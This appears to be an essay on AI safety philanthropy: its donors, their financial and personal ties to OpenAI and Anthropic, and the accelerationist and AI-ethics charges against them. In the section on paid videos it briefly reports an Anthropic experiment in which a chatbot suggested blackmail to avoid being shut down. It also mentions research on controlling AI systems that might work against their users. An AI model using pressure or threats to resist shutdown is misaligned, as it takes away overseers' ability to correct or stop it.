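# Two opposed charges against AI safety philanthropy: that it aims to restrict the AI industry, and that it promotes it

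## The donors, their ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the two charges

Safety philanthropy is private giving to research, training, policy work and advocacy aimed at reducing catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI). Its donors worry that someone could use AI to design a lethal pathogen, that an authoritarian government could use it to make its rule permanent, or that people could lose control of AI systems acting on their own. The worst of these dangers count as existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. A few wealthy people, most of whom made their money in software or cryptocurrency, pay for much of the work. Some critics say these donors want to hold the AI industry back, while others say they are helping to sell its products.

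Many of the donors come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour. It draws on utilitarian ethics, particularly the philosopher Peter Singer's writing, and its members compare causes by asking how important and neglected a problem is and whether money can help solve it. Many of them would fund malaria prevention before a local food bank. The same reasoning led some of them to AI years before ChatGPT. Alexander Berger, who runs the field's largest funder, says in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that the early case rested on "a low probability, but a really big outcome".

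### Who gives, and what the money buys

The largest donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former journalist. They give through a foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient Giving, an adviser and grantmaker that the couple co-founded, finds and vets the grants. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. In *The story behind our new name*, Coefficient Giving describes itself as having been "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" for most of its history. It now advises other rich donors too. These donors supplied more than $100 million in 2024, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), and more than twice that in roughly the first ten months of 2025. Most of their money has gone to global health, though, so the AI grants still depend heavily on Moskovitz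 and Tuna's money.

The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025) put the donors' total giving at more than $4 billion. More than $580 million of that, or roughly one dollar in seven, had gone to building a field of researchers on catastrophic AI risk. Later totals are higher and hard to reconcile. Smith reported $7 billion in September 2026, and Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported more than $8 billion that November, although Coefficient Giving expected to give away only about $2 billion in all of 2026. Some of the totals may include pledges, or the actual total in 2025 may have been well above $4 billion. The $580 million figure for AI matters most here, and it dates from before the 2026 surge.

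In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen sort the AI grants by purpose. They call one purpose visibility, which means finding out what AI systems can do and telling people about it. These grants fund tests for dangerous abilities, forecasts and journalism. Other grants fund safeguards, both technical (methods for detecting or blocking harmful behaviour) and legal, including proposals to make large developers adopt safety practices. The rest fund capacity, meaning fellowships, courses and conferences that bring people into the field.

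Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that might work against their users, received a grant of $36.6 million in November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, received $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million more in 2021. The Center for AI Safety received $5.2 million in 2022, the year before it organised a public letter warning of a "risk of extinction from AI". Other funding has paid for AI advisers in congressional offices. Kindora's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists recent Good Ventures grants from tax data, including $3 million for a training programme in AI alignment, $2.5 million for an AI centre at Berkeley and $9.4 million for mosquito nets in Nigeria.

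The other donors are smaller, and one no longer gives. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave another cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The gift was worth more than $600 million on paper. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, briefly looked like a rival to Moskovitz as a funder, and his Future Fund promised money to many nonprofits in 2022. FTX collapsed that November, and some grantees had to return money they had already received. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. His case is one reason charities in this field are now nervous about depending on a single donor.

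### The charges

Accelerationists, some of whom reject the label, want companies to develop AI fast and governments to regulate it lightly. The accelerationist charge is that safety philanthropy spreads alarm in order to restrict the AI industry. On this account, donors pay for frightening research, for journalists and advocates who publicise it, and for policy staff who use the fear to get laws passed. They argue that this slows American companies but not Chinese ones.

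The other charge comes from AI ethics, the research tradition concerned with harms of AI already in use, such as bias, surveillance, labour exploitation and concentrated power. The charge is that safety philanthropy spreads talk of doom that advertises and entrenches leading AI companies. Critics argue that warning that a product might end the world helps to sell it, because the warning implies that the product is very powerful. They also argue that talk of doom draws attention away from harms that present-day rules could address and towards rules that only rich companies can afford to meet.

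In both disputes, a frontier company is one that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) or Google. Entrenchment is a lasting advantage for companies that already lead. Regulatory capture, which can lead to entrenchment, is the shaping of regulation to serve a company or industry rather than the public. Much of the argument is about licences for developing advanced AI and about compute thresholds, which are rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set number of computing operations. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued in Politico's 2023 investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that only some companies could accommodate a licensing regime, so it would lock in existing monopolies. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, answered that rules aimed at frontier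 models burden the richest companies and spare start-ups.

The charge of capture also comes from outside the left and academia. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to federal agencies in 2024 that large AI companies were "advancing their own anti-competitive agenda" through fellows supported by outside donors. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) quotes the letter and reports that Cruz named Moskovitz in it. Bass (2026), a hostile post on the social network X, makes both charges, claiming that Anthropic profits from fear and seeks regulatory capture, and that the fear will also slow American AI until China wins.

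Both sides can cite the funder's own statement of its preferences. Berger and Oehlsen write that governments have a crucial role in reducing catastrophic risks and should use many of the levers they already have, which an accelerationist would take as evidence that the funder aims to restrict the industry. They also write that they often find regulation of smaller-scale harms too restrictive, and that they are typically sceptical of rules that would do little about the worst cases. Someone who studies biased hiring software would object to this preference because it favours the industry.

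### Grants, shares, marriages and jobs

The oldest link is to OpenAI. In 2016 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, led a $50 million investment in Asana, a software company that Moskovitz founded and led. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a little-known nonprofit laboratory, a $30 million grant for safety work. The grant bought no shares, as Levine told Politico. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, served on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025). Moskovitz later fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business, according to a New York Times article excerpted in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

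The donors were investors in Anthropic from the start. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, saying that safety would be its priority. Tallinn led its first large funding round, which raised $124 million that year, and Moskovitz took part. Moskovitz also served as a board observer, so he could attend board meetings but not vote. He told Politico in 2023 that he invested with the same aim he had in his nonprofit work. FTX also invested $500 million. Fortune reports that its stake sold for $884 million in 2024, which went towards repaying FTX's customers.

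There are also personal links to Anthropic. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, and once shared a home with Dario. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance and policy, held one of four seats on Anthropic's board in 2023 and left in 2024. Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET, later became head of RAND, a large research organisation that received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2023 to study AI risk. That September he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. RAND called him a "financially disinterested trustee".

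People have also moved from the funder to Anthropic, which had hired Karnofsky by early 2025. He led the February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company means to handle risks from its own models. Joe Carlsmith followed in November 2025. He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led the team that examined, in its own shorthand, whether AI would come soon, move fast, be big and be bad. Carlsmith (2025) explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that his new job was to help design Claude's character. At least one notable move was to OpenAI's nonprofit side, the OpenAI Foundation, which hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its work on AI for preventing and treating disease.

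The social overlap is harder to measure. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice the combined number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group. The Amodeis have distanced themselves from the movement, although Dario has publicly signed its pledge to give away at least a tenth of his income. Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving, which makes it an example of the overlap too.

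The links show access and a common outlook. They also show that the people who grade, fund and run these organisations often know one another well. They do not show that a grant was made to suit Anthropic. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, six years before Anthropic existed, so hope of a return on Anthropic shares cannot explain a grant from 2017. It could still affect grants made after 2021. Bias can also arise without any improper motive, because donors often back people who already agree with them, as the Washington Examiner points out in its report on CSET. In research, this is funding selection, a bias that arises because funders choose whom to support, even though no researcher changes a result.

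### What happened to Moskovitz's shares

Moskovitz promised in 2023 that any returns from Anthropic would be "entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit so that they would not personally profit from a sale. Levine, speaking for the couple, confirmed the transfer to the New York Times in November 2026 but declined to name the nonprofit.

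The Washington Examiner wrote in April 2026 that Moskovitz had transferred the stake to "his charity", and that it had reportedly grown to about $500 million. Bass names Good Ventures as the holder and puts the stake's value at $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about sixteen months later. The $7.7 billion figure has circulated widely.

Good Ventures' public tax filings do not support it. The latest one in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* covers the year to June 2024, which ended months before the transfer. It shows net assets of $7.76 billion, but this is not confirmation, because the figure covers everything the foundation owned at the time, less its debts. Kindora's newer data appears to list total assets of $10.1 billion, also without a breakdown by holding. Neither source shows what the Anthropic shares are worth, or whether Good Ventures has them.

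The recipient may well be another organization. Coefficient Giving is a limited liability company with several affiliated tax-exempt nonprofits, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. The Good Ventures filings also cover only part of the couple's giving. They show a total of about $1.6 billion in charitable disbursements up to June 2024, while Coefficient Giving said it had directed more than $4 billion by November 2025. Sixteen more months of grants at the foundation's usual pace would not close that gap, so much of the money must have gone through other channels.

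Still, the $7.7 billion figure is not absurd. The New York Times described the stake as worth billions, and Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between February and November 2026, from $380 billion to $1.5 trillion, so any figure from the summer would now be out of date. The evidence shows only that the stake is worth billions and is held in a nonprofit whose name is not public.

### Personal gain and grant budgets

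"Financial ties to Anthropic" can mean that a person gets richer when the company does well, or that a charity has more to give away. Critics and defenders often switch between these meanings. Levine was answering the first complaint when he told Politico in 2023 that it was misguided to think the funder, its donors or its grantees had "pecuniary interests" at heart. Bass's 2026 argument is mostly about the second meaning. It holds that organisations funded by grants from Anthropic shares would shrink or close if Anthropic failed, so they cannot risk damaging it.

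| Who | Richer if Anthropic's shares rise? | More grant money if they rise? |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna, 2021 to early 2025 | On paper, though Moskovitz had promised the returns to charity | Yes, if he kept the promise |
| Moskovitz and Tuna since the transfer | Not from this stake, according to their spokesman | Yes, if the unnamed nonprofit funds such work |
| Muehlhauser while on Anthropic's board | No, according to Open Philanthropy | Possibly, for the programme he ran |
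| Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky | Yes, through a co-founder's shares | Yes, through the co-founders' pledge |
| Anthropic employees who donate | Yes | Yes, and the company matches gifts of shares |
| Staff of a safety nonprofit | Usually not directly | Yes, if their funders hold the shares |

The charge of personal interest is strongest against Karnofsky, who was still directing Open Philanthropy's AI strategy in 2023, when his wife was president of Anthropic, a company whose value that strategy might affect. The complaint against Moskovitz has weakened. He has given away shares worth billions, which suggests he isn't trying to profit from them, and he has publicly urged Anthropic to slow down.

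The transfer did nothing to solve the separate problem of budgets. A grantmaker can be indifferent to money for its own sake and still want a larger budget because it believes the budget saves lives. A researcher who hopes that a funder's shares will pay for the next five years of work has a reason to be gentle with the company that issued them, or harder on its competitors. Disclosure rules written for shareholders would not cover this researcher, who may own no shares. Whether this influences anyone's work is an empirical question that can't be settled from Bass's post or the list of ties above.

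### After the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, which Pollard values at $112 billion at the offering price. That implies they hold about $140 billion in total, or an average of $20 billion each, of which they would each keep roughly $4 billion on average after fulfilling the pledge. A month before the listing, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reported that the company's filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable. Transformer had valued the same pledge at $37.8 billion in March. Its value tripled in about eight months because the share price rose, and it could also fall.

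Anthropic also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation. It matches employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own, and the cost was large enough to appear as a non-cash expense in the figures shown to prospective investors, according to Weinberg in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*. Most of the money will take a while to arrive, because many of the 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

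In the most quoted forecast, Berger told Smith that giving from AI wealth could reach about $40 billion a year, or "four or five Gates Foundations". TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* traces the number to Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff added up the likely charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees, and got about $370 billion. Spending a tenth of that each year gives $37 billion, which Berger rounded up. The estimate depends on both companies going public at the expected valuations, and OpenAI's listing was still a plan when Berger spoke. It also assumes a payout rate that few foundations sustain. Ransohoff thought the total could approach $100 billion a year if valuations doubled and donors spent faster.

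The $40 billion is an estimate for all causes, and nobody knows what share would go to AI safety. Coefficient Giving expects about half of its 2026 giving to go to global health charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Pollard found that antipoverty and animal welfare groups were also preparing for Anthropic money. But AI safety is a small enough field that even a tiny share would transform it. If it received 1.5 per cent of the $40 billion, it would get slightly more in one year than Open Philanthropy gave it in its first decade of funding the field.

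Much of that money would come from people who work at the companies that safety groups examine. Karnofsky wrote in early 2026 that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the kinds of nonprofits that might review the company from outside. The policy he had just helped to revise requires such reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic, and it isn't obvious how a reviewer that depends on employees' donations would meet that requirement. Nonprofits differ on whether to accept industry money. The evaluator METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, while Epoch AI, which tracks the technology's progress, accepts money from large AI companies. When Transformer asked around in March 2026, the Center for AI Safety and two other research groups, FAR AI and MIRI, had no published conflict-of-interest policy on gifts from frontier company employees.

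The choice of recipients may matter more than any such policy. Donors with Anthropic shares seem more likely to favour groups that test models or do technical research than groups that want to stop the company from training new ones. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group of the second kind, has already accused Coefficient Giving of refusing it money "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Berger rejects the general suspicion. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", he told Smith. He has also said he does not expect Coefficient Giving to dominate the new giving. More funders would make the field less dependent on one couple's judgement. But if most of them hold Anthropic stock, a fall in its price would cut their budgets at the same time, and TNW observes that this could happen just when outside scrutiny of AI was most needed.

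## The accelerationist charge: from grants to restrictions

Accelerationists object mainly to what earlier grants have already done, though they also worry about the money that Anthropic's shares may bring to safety groups. They argue that grants to researchers, congressional fellows, journalists and video makers alarm the public, and that this alarm leads to new rules. The charge fails if either step is wrong, for example if the funded warnings change nobody's mind or if the public grew alarmed for other reasons.

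The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) contains one of the fullest versions of this charge. The group, which campaigns against online censorship, argues that safety organisations publicise alarming incidents, that philanthropy subsidises the journalists who cover them, and that "the resulting fear strengthens demands for evaluators and regulators to acquire greater power".

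### The billion-dollar count

Most versions of the charge rely on figures from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic. She put the funding at half a billion dollars in 2023 and more than $1 billion by 2025. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that she has mapped hundreds of groups and traces much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. She considers these groups a top-down movement, with Open Philanthropy "by far" its largest donor.

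Weiss-Blatt's total passed $1 billion largely because she added $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. In a post on X, preserved in a bookmark collection called *Test Information Space*, she explained that the data behind two earlier totals, $500 million and $883 million, had left this money out. Adding it raised the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The $665 million is probably Buterin's 2021 cryptocurrency gift, in which case a single donation makes up more than half of the $1.1 billion. The figure is also what the institute received, and it may have spent a very different amount.

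Even so, the count is roughly right. Open Philanthropy alone had put more than $580 million into the field by 2025. But the count includes all work to study or reduce existential risk, from mathematical research on controlling AI systems to frightening videos. It is therefore an upper limit on what donors spent on persuasion, and they probably spent far less.

In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, cited Weiss-Blatt's research and blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI. He said donors had manufactured that distrust with "propaganda money". His claim went beyond Weiss-Blatt's estimate of how much donors gave, and the money's effect on public opinion is much harder to establish.

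The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, has since published larger numbers, claiming that a network around Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion and has another $37.8 billion in pledges. Pixel Envy's blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* criticises the New York Post for repeating the figures without explaining who was behind the report. More basically, both figures seem to include money not earmarked for AI. The $37.8 billion matches Transformer's March 2026 estimate of the Anthropic founders' pledge, which is a promise to give to charity in general. The $5.9 billion is ten times what Open Philanthropy had spent on AI by 2025, and looks more like its giving to all causes, including mosquito nets.

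### The charge reaches the Pentagon

By September 2026 senior American officials were making the charge. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X that month. Its under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, called the movement's ideology "dangerous", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to "strong arm" the military. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) interpret the attacks as an attempt to discredit anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation.

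Conservative media took up the theme. In *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, Mizell (2026) reported for Fox News that critics saw a coordinated campaign and that Coefficient Giving was considering a $1 billion push on AI. Pirate Wires (2026), a technology publication, discussed the charitable money that would follow the AI companies' stock market listings. Sacks, who has left his White House post, backs a political group that planned to spend more than $100 million on Republicans in the midterm elections, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*.

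### Fellows in Senate offices

The evidence for the charge is strongest in Washington. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon is a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology specialists in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, as federal law allows. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* found more than a dozen of its AI fellows at work in October 2023.

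Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the majority leader's chief allies on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and on the House and Senate committees that handle science and commerce.

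Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, answered that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Levine said that Open Philanthropy had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon's founders were still its consultants. These replies are in some tension with an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also said there that it valued ideological diversity and required no particular worldview.

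It is harder to tell how much the fellows influenced policy. Open Philanthropy's website listed "drafting legislation" among their tasks, and at least two attended a closed Senate forum with the heads of large technology companies. But Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law about semiconductors and research. Both offices had a reason to play down an outsider's influence.

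Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at the Project On Government Oversight, objected to the arrangement regardless of what the fellows believed. He argued that nobody should work in Congress on an issue in which the organisation paying them has a policy interest. Zwetsloot's best defence is that Congress employs too few people who understand the technology, and that corporate lobbyists would overpower it without the fellows' help. TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also pay for technology fellows.

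The closest example of a complete link between grants and restrictions involves RAND. In April 2023, the month Open Philanthropy gave RAND a grant for research on AI risk, Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist there, circulated a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and he asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he made that request because the plan wasn't final. In September Alstott testified to a Senate panel about existential risk, and Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony he heard "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

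The grant, Alstott's proposal and the senator's alarm all came within six months. RAND said the money had no bearing on its recommendations. That may well be true, because Alstott was already known as an effective altruist and the grant need not have changed his mind. But grants can also influence policy by giving people who already hold a view more time and a better platform. Sam Altman had also urged Congress to license advanced AI.

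### Paid videos and paid reporters

For about a decade, donors mostly tried to persuade elite institutions. They turned to a mass audience only recently, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, published in April 2026. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60 per cent of their posts during that time dealt with AI's impact on society. Posts about either workplace automation or catastrophe counted. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects since 2025 and says on its application form that it plans to spend $100,000 a month.

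ControlAI, a British nonprofit, pays established channels because few people watch its own. The videos on its YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views in total. A single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. It also sponsored an episode of SciShow, a popular science programme, which drew 1.8 million.

Some of this work plainly exploits fear. ControlAI's collaborations include a video titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". At the Frame event, the YouTuber Drew Spartz described a video he had made about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped at first, but became a hit with 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title. Sponsored hosts don't always share their sponsors' views, however. Hank Green, whose programme ControlAI sponsored, says he leans towards thinking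 it "silly" to expect AI to kill everyone.

The budgets are also modest. The Future of Life Institute's $100,000 a month comes to $1.2 million a year, about a thousandth of the billion dollars Weiss-Blatt cites. Industry groups pay influencers too. Pixel Envy quotes a Wired report that marketing agencies offered $5,000 per TikTok video to spread the message of Build American AI, which opposes state-by-state rules.

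The dispute about newspapers centres on the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg, the Guardian and NBC News and pays their salaries. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* traces Tarbell's money to Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and two other funds with ties to effective altruism, and argues that the reporters amplify the donors' concerns. The Dossier's more openly hostile *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* uses Tarbell's published accounts to put the average cost of a funded article at over $7,600, with some grants as high as $20,000.

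The conflict of interest is real, and a reader of a fellow's story about AI risk would want to know who paid the fellow. The price per article is weaker evidence, since a long investigation can cost a newsroom that much in wages. A fair test would compare the fellows' stories with those of colleagues on the same beat at the same outlets. Even if the fellows' stories were gloomier, the funding might not be the cause, because reporters who already worry about AI seem more likely to apply.

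Critics and defenders also disagree about how coordinated the AI safety network is. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, points to a $500,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute to the Center for Humane Technology, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. That seems clearly to be an attempt to coordinate a message. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the network was "more fragmented and less sinister" than its critics claimed. Large donors also don't fund all of the alarm about AI. Weiss-Blatt herself describes Stop AI, a protest group with slogans such as "AI Will Kill Us All", as a volunteer effort outside the well-funded network.

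### China, America and the sources of distrust

As evidence that the money had worked, Sacks cited polling in which 83 per cent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. He attributed the gap to donors.

That argument assumes that Americans would feel much as Chinese respondents do if nobody had funded safety groups. But the two countries differ in other ways, such as how much the government controls the news, what people feel free to tell a pollster, how much living standards have risen in recent decades and which AI products people use. Any of these could produce a gap in opinion, and comparing two countries at one moment cannot separate their effects. Cause and effect could also run the other way, with advocates spending money where people are already receptive. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes the recent surge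 of discontent with AI companies as a new opportunity for safety groups, which suggests that some of the discontent came first.

Better evidence would show opinion before and after a campaign, or compare the United States with similar countries where safety donors spend little. Researchers can also show warnings to randomly chosen people and measure the difference. In a study described in Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, researchers gave more than 10,000 participants different accounts of AI. Stories about future catastrophe increased concern, which partly supports Sacks. But participants still worried more about present harms such as job loss, bias and disinformation. The researchers, whom SciTechDaily names as Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, concluded that talk of long-term risks does not automatically distract people from present ones.

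A second experiment gives less reason to think that alarm about AI will lead to new laws. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that researchers warned Americans that transformative AI could arrive as early as 2026, but that most did not change their minds about when automation would affect them or what the government should do. A single warning in a survey is much weaker than years of headlines, so these experiments may understate what a long campaign could achieve.

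Surveys also suggest that most people worry more about other effects of AI than about extinction. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among potential concerns, behind job losses and the effect on human relationships. The group's background gives it some reason to conclude that the message about existential risk needs better marketing. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken in late May and early June 2026, in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. By contrast, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 70 per cent of Americans expected AI to cut jobs.

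Weiss-Blatt seems to agree. A 2026 post from her newsletter, listed in Reletter's *AI PANIC*, describes years of messages about human extinction that "failed to resonate" with the public. If so, those messages can hardly explain why most Americans distrust AI.

Accelerationists could answer that safety groups have learned from this and now stoke whichever fears work. Some evidence supports this, since the Frame Fellowship accepted posts about jobs and Weiss-Blatt's post describes a shift in messaging. But most of the programmes that pay creators began in 2025 and 2026, too late to explain much of the distrust Sacks described in November 2025. People can also worry about losing their jobs without sponsored posts prompting them.

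Fear of extinction spread widely in September 2026, after a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that the resignation was part of an orchestrated media strategy, and cites a $20,159 scholarship that Coxon reportedly received from Good Ventures in 2022. Goertzel concedes that the exact sum is "online gossip", because records naming recipients no longer seem to be public, and that Coxon's fears appear sincere. A scholarship four years earlier would connect Coxon to the donors, but it would be very weak evidence of who planned the post.

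The response to earlier resignations is more informative. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. The message had hardly changed, so something else probably explains Coxon's reach. Lichtenberg points to worries about electricity bills and a backlash against data centres, which majorities of Americans first opposed in February and March 2026. A senior Anthropic researcher's public support for Coxon also helped, and chance may have helped too, since posts can spread simply because other people are already sharing them.

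Soon afterwards, a Politico poll found that 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. That is far above Jain's 27 per cent, but the questions differed, and someone can see a moderate risk without thinking extinction likely. Nolan and Forlini observe that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration began attacking effective altruism. Donors may still have played a role, since years of grants may have trained the people who were ready with an explanation when the public wanted one. I expect that effect to be real but much smaller than Sacks suggests.

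### From alarm to rules

In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65 per cent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 53 per cent of Republicans agreed. Lawmakers also noticed Coxon's post. Lichtenberg reports that Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days. Cruz had attacked Moskovitz's network in 2024, so it probably hadn't won him over.

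Federal policy has nonetheless moved little. In September 2026 the Trump administration was still trying to prevent AI regulation, and Trump rejected an international slowdown despite warnings from Altman and Dario Amodei. There is more evidence for the charge in the states, some of which have discussed or passed rules that groups tied to effective altruism championed, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Pixel Envy.

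Local opposition to data centres may be the AI industry's most visible obstacle. Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had welcomed data centres, moved to pause or restrict them that summer. Electricity prices are a likelier explanation for this opposition than fear of a rogue superintelligence.

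### What the donors wanted

Accelerationists are right that safety philanthropy is organised, well funded and politically active. Its donors have paid for staff in offices that write AI bills, reporters in large newsrooms and videos made for millions of viewers. If an oil company had built the same network, most journalists would call it a lobby. But there is no good evidence that the money caused Americans' distrust of AI, and there is plenty of evidence for other causes.

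The claim about motive is also unproved. Donors who believe that AI could kill everyone would fund warnings whether or not they wanted to hold the industry back, so the warnings alone cannot show which aim came first. Adelstein makes the related point that a risk does not become less serious just because some rich people believe in it.

Open Philanthropy's early statements don't read like a plan to restrict AI. Berger and Oehlsen quote a 2020 post in which Muehlhauser wondered whether tighter regulation would reduce catastrophic risks or increase them, and whether speeding up AI might lead to better outcomes. They also describe funding research that undercut their fears. One group they supported found that language models could help people with little laboratory training develop pathogens, but RAND, which they also supported, found no substantial increase in the risk of a biological attack.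 Open Philanthropy once gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged its views on AI risk.

Coefficient Giving's broader reply is that it wants faster scientific and technological progress. It has supported the biochemist David Baker's use of AI to develop vaccines for hepatitis C and syphilis, and a spokesperson told Roytburg that AI had "enormous potential to accelerate science". This is a good answer to the charge that the donors simply dislike technology, but a weaker one to the accelerationists' narrower complaint. A funder can pay for AI-designed vaccines and still want the law to restrain the companies building the most powerful models, as Coefficient Giving does.

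## The AI-ethics charge: from warnings to sales and protection

Accelerationists think warnings about AI hurt the companies building it, while critics from AI ethics think they help those companies, and some of these critics blame the donors. In late November 2022, around the launch of ChatGPT, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru wrote in Wired that effective altruism was pushing a dangerous brand of "AI safety". She argued that donors who feared a superintelligence would go rogue were helping to pay for the race to build one.

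Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed the argument in a 2024 paper on what they call the TESCREAL ideologies. Torres explains the acronym in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation with Gebru. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism (radically enhancing people with technology), extropianism (the first organised transhumanist movement, from around 1990), singularitarianism (the expectation that an AI will improve itself until it far surpasses people), cosmism (spreading into space and re-engineering the universe), rationalism (training oneself to reason better), effective altruism and longtermism (the view that how the far future goes matters most).

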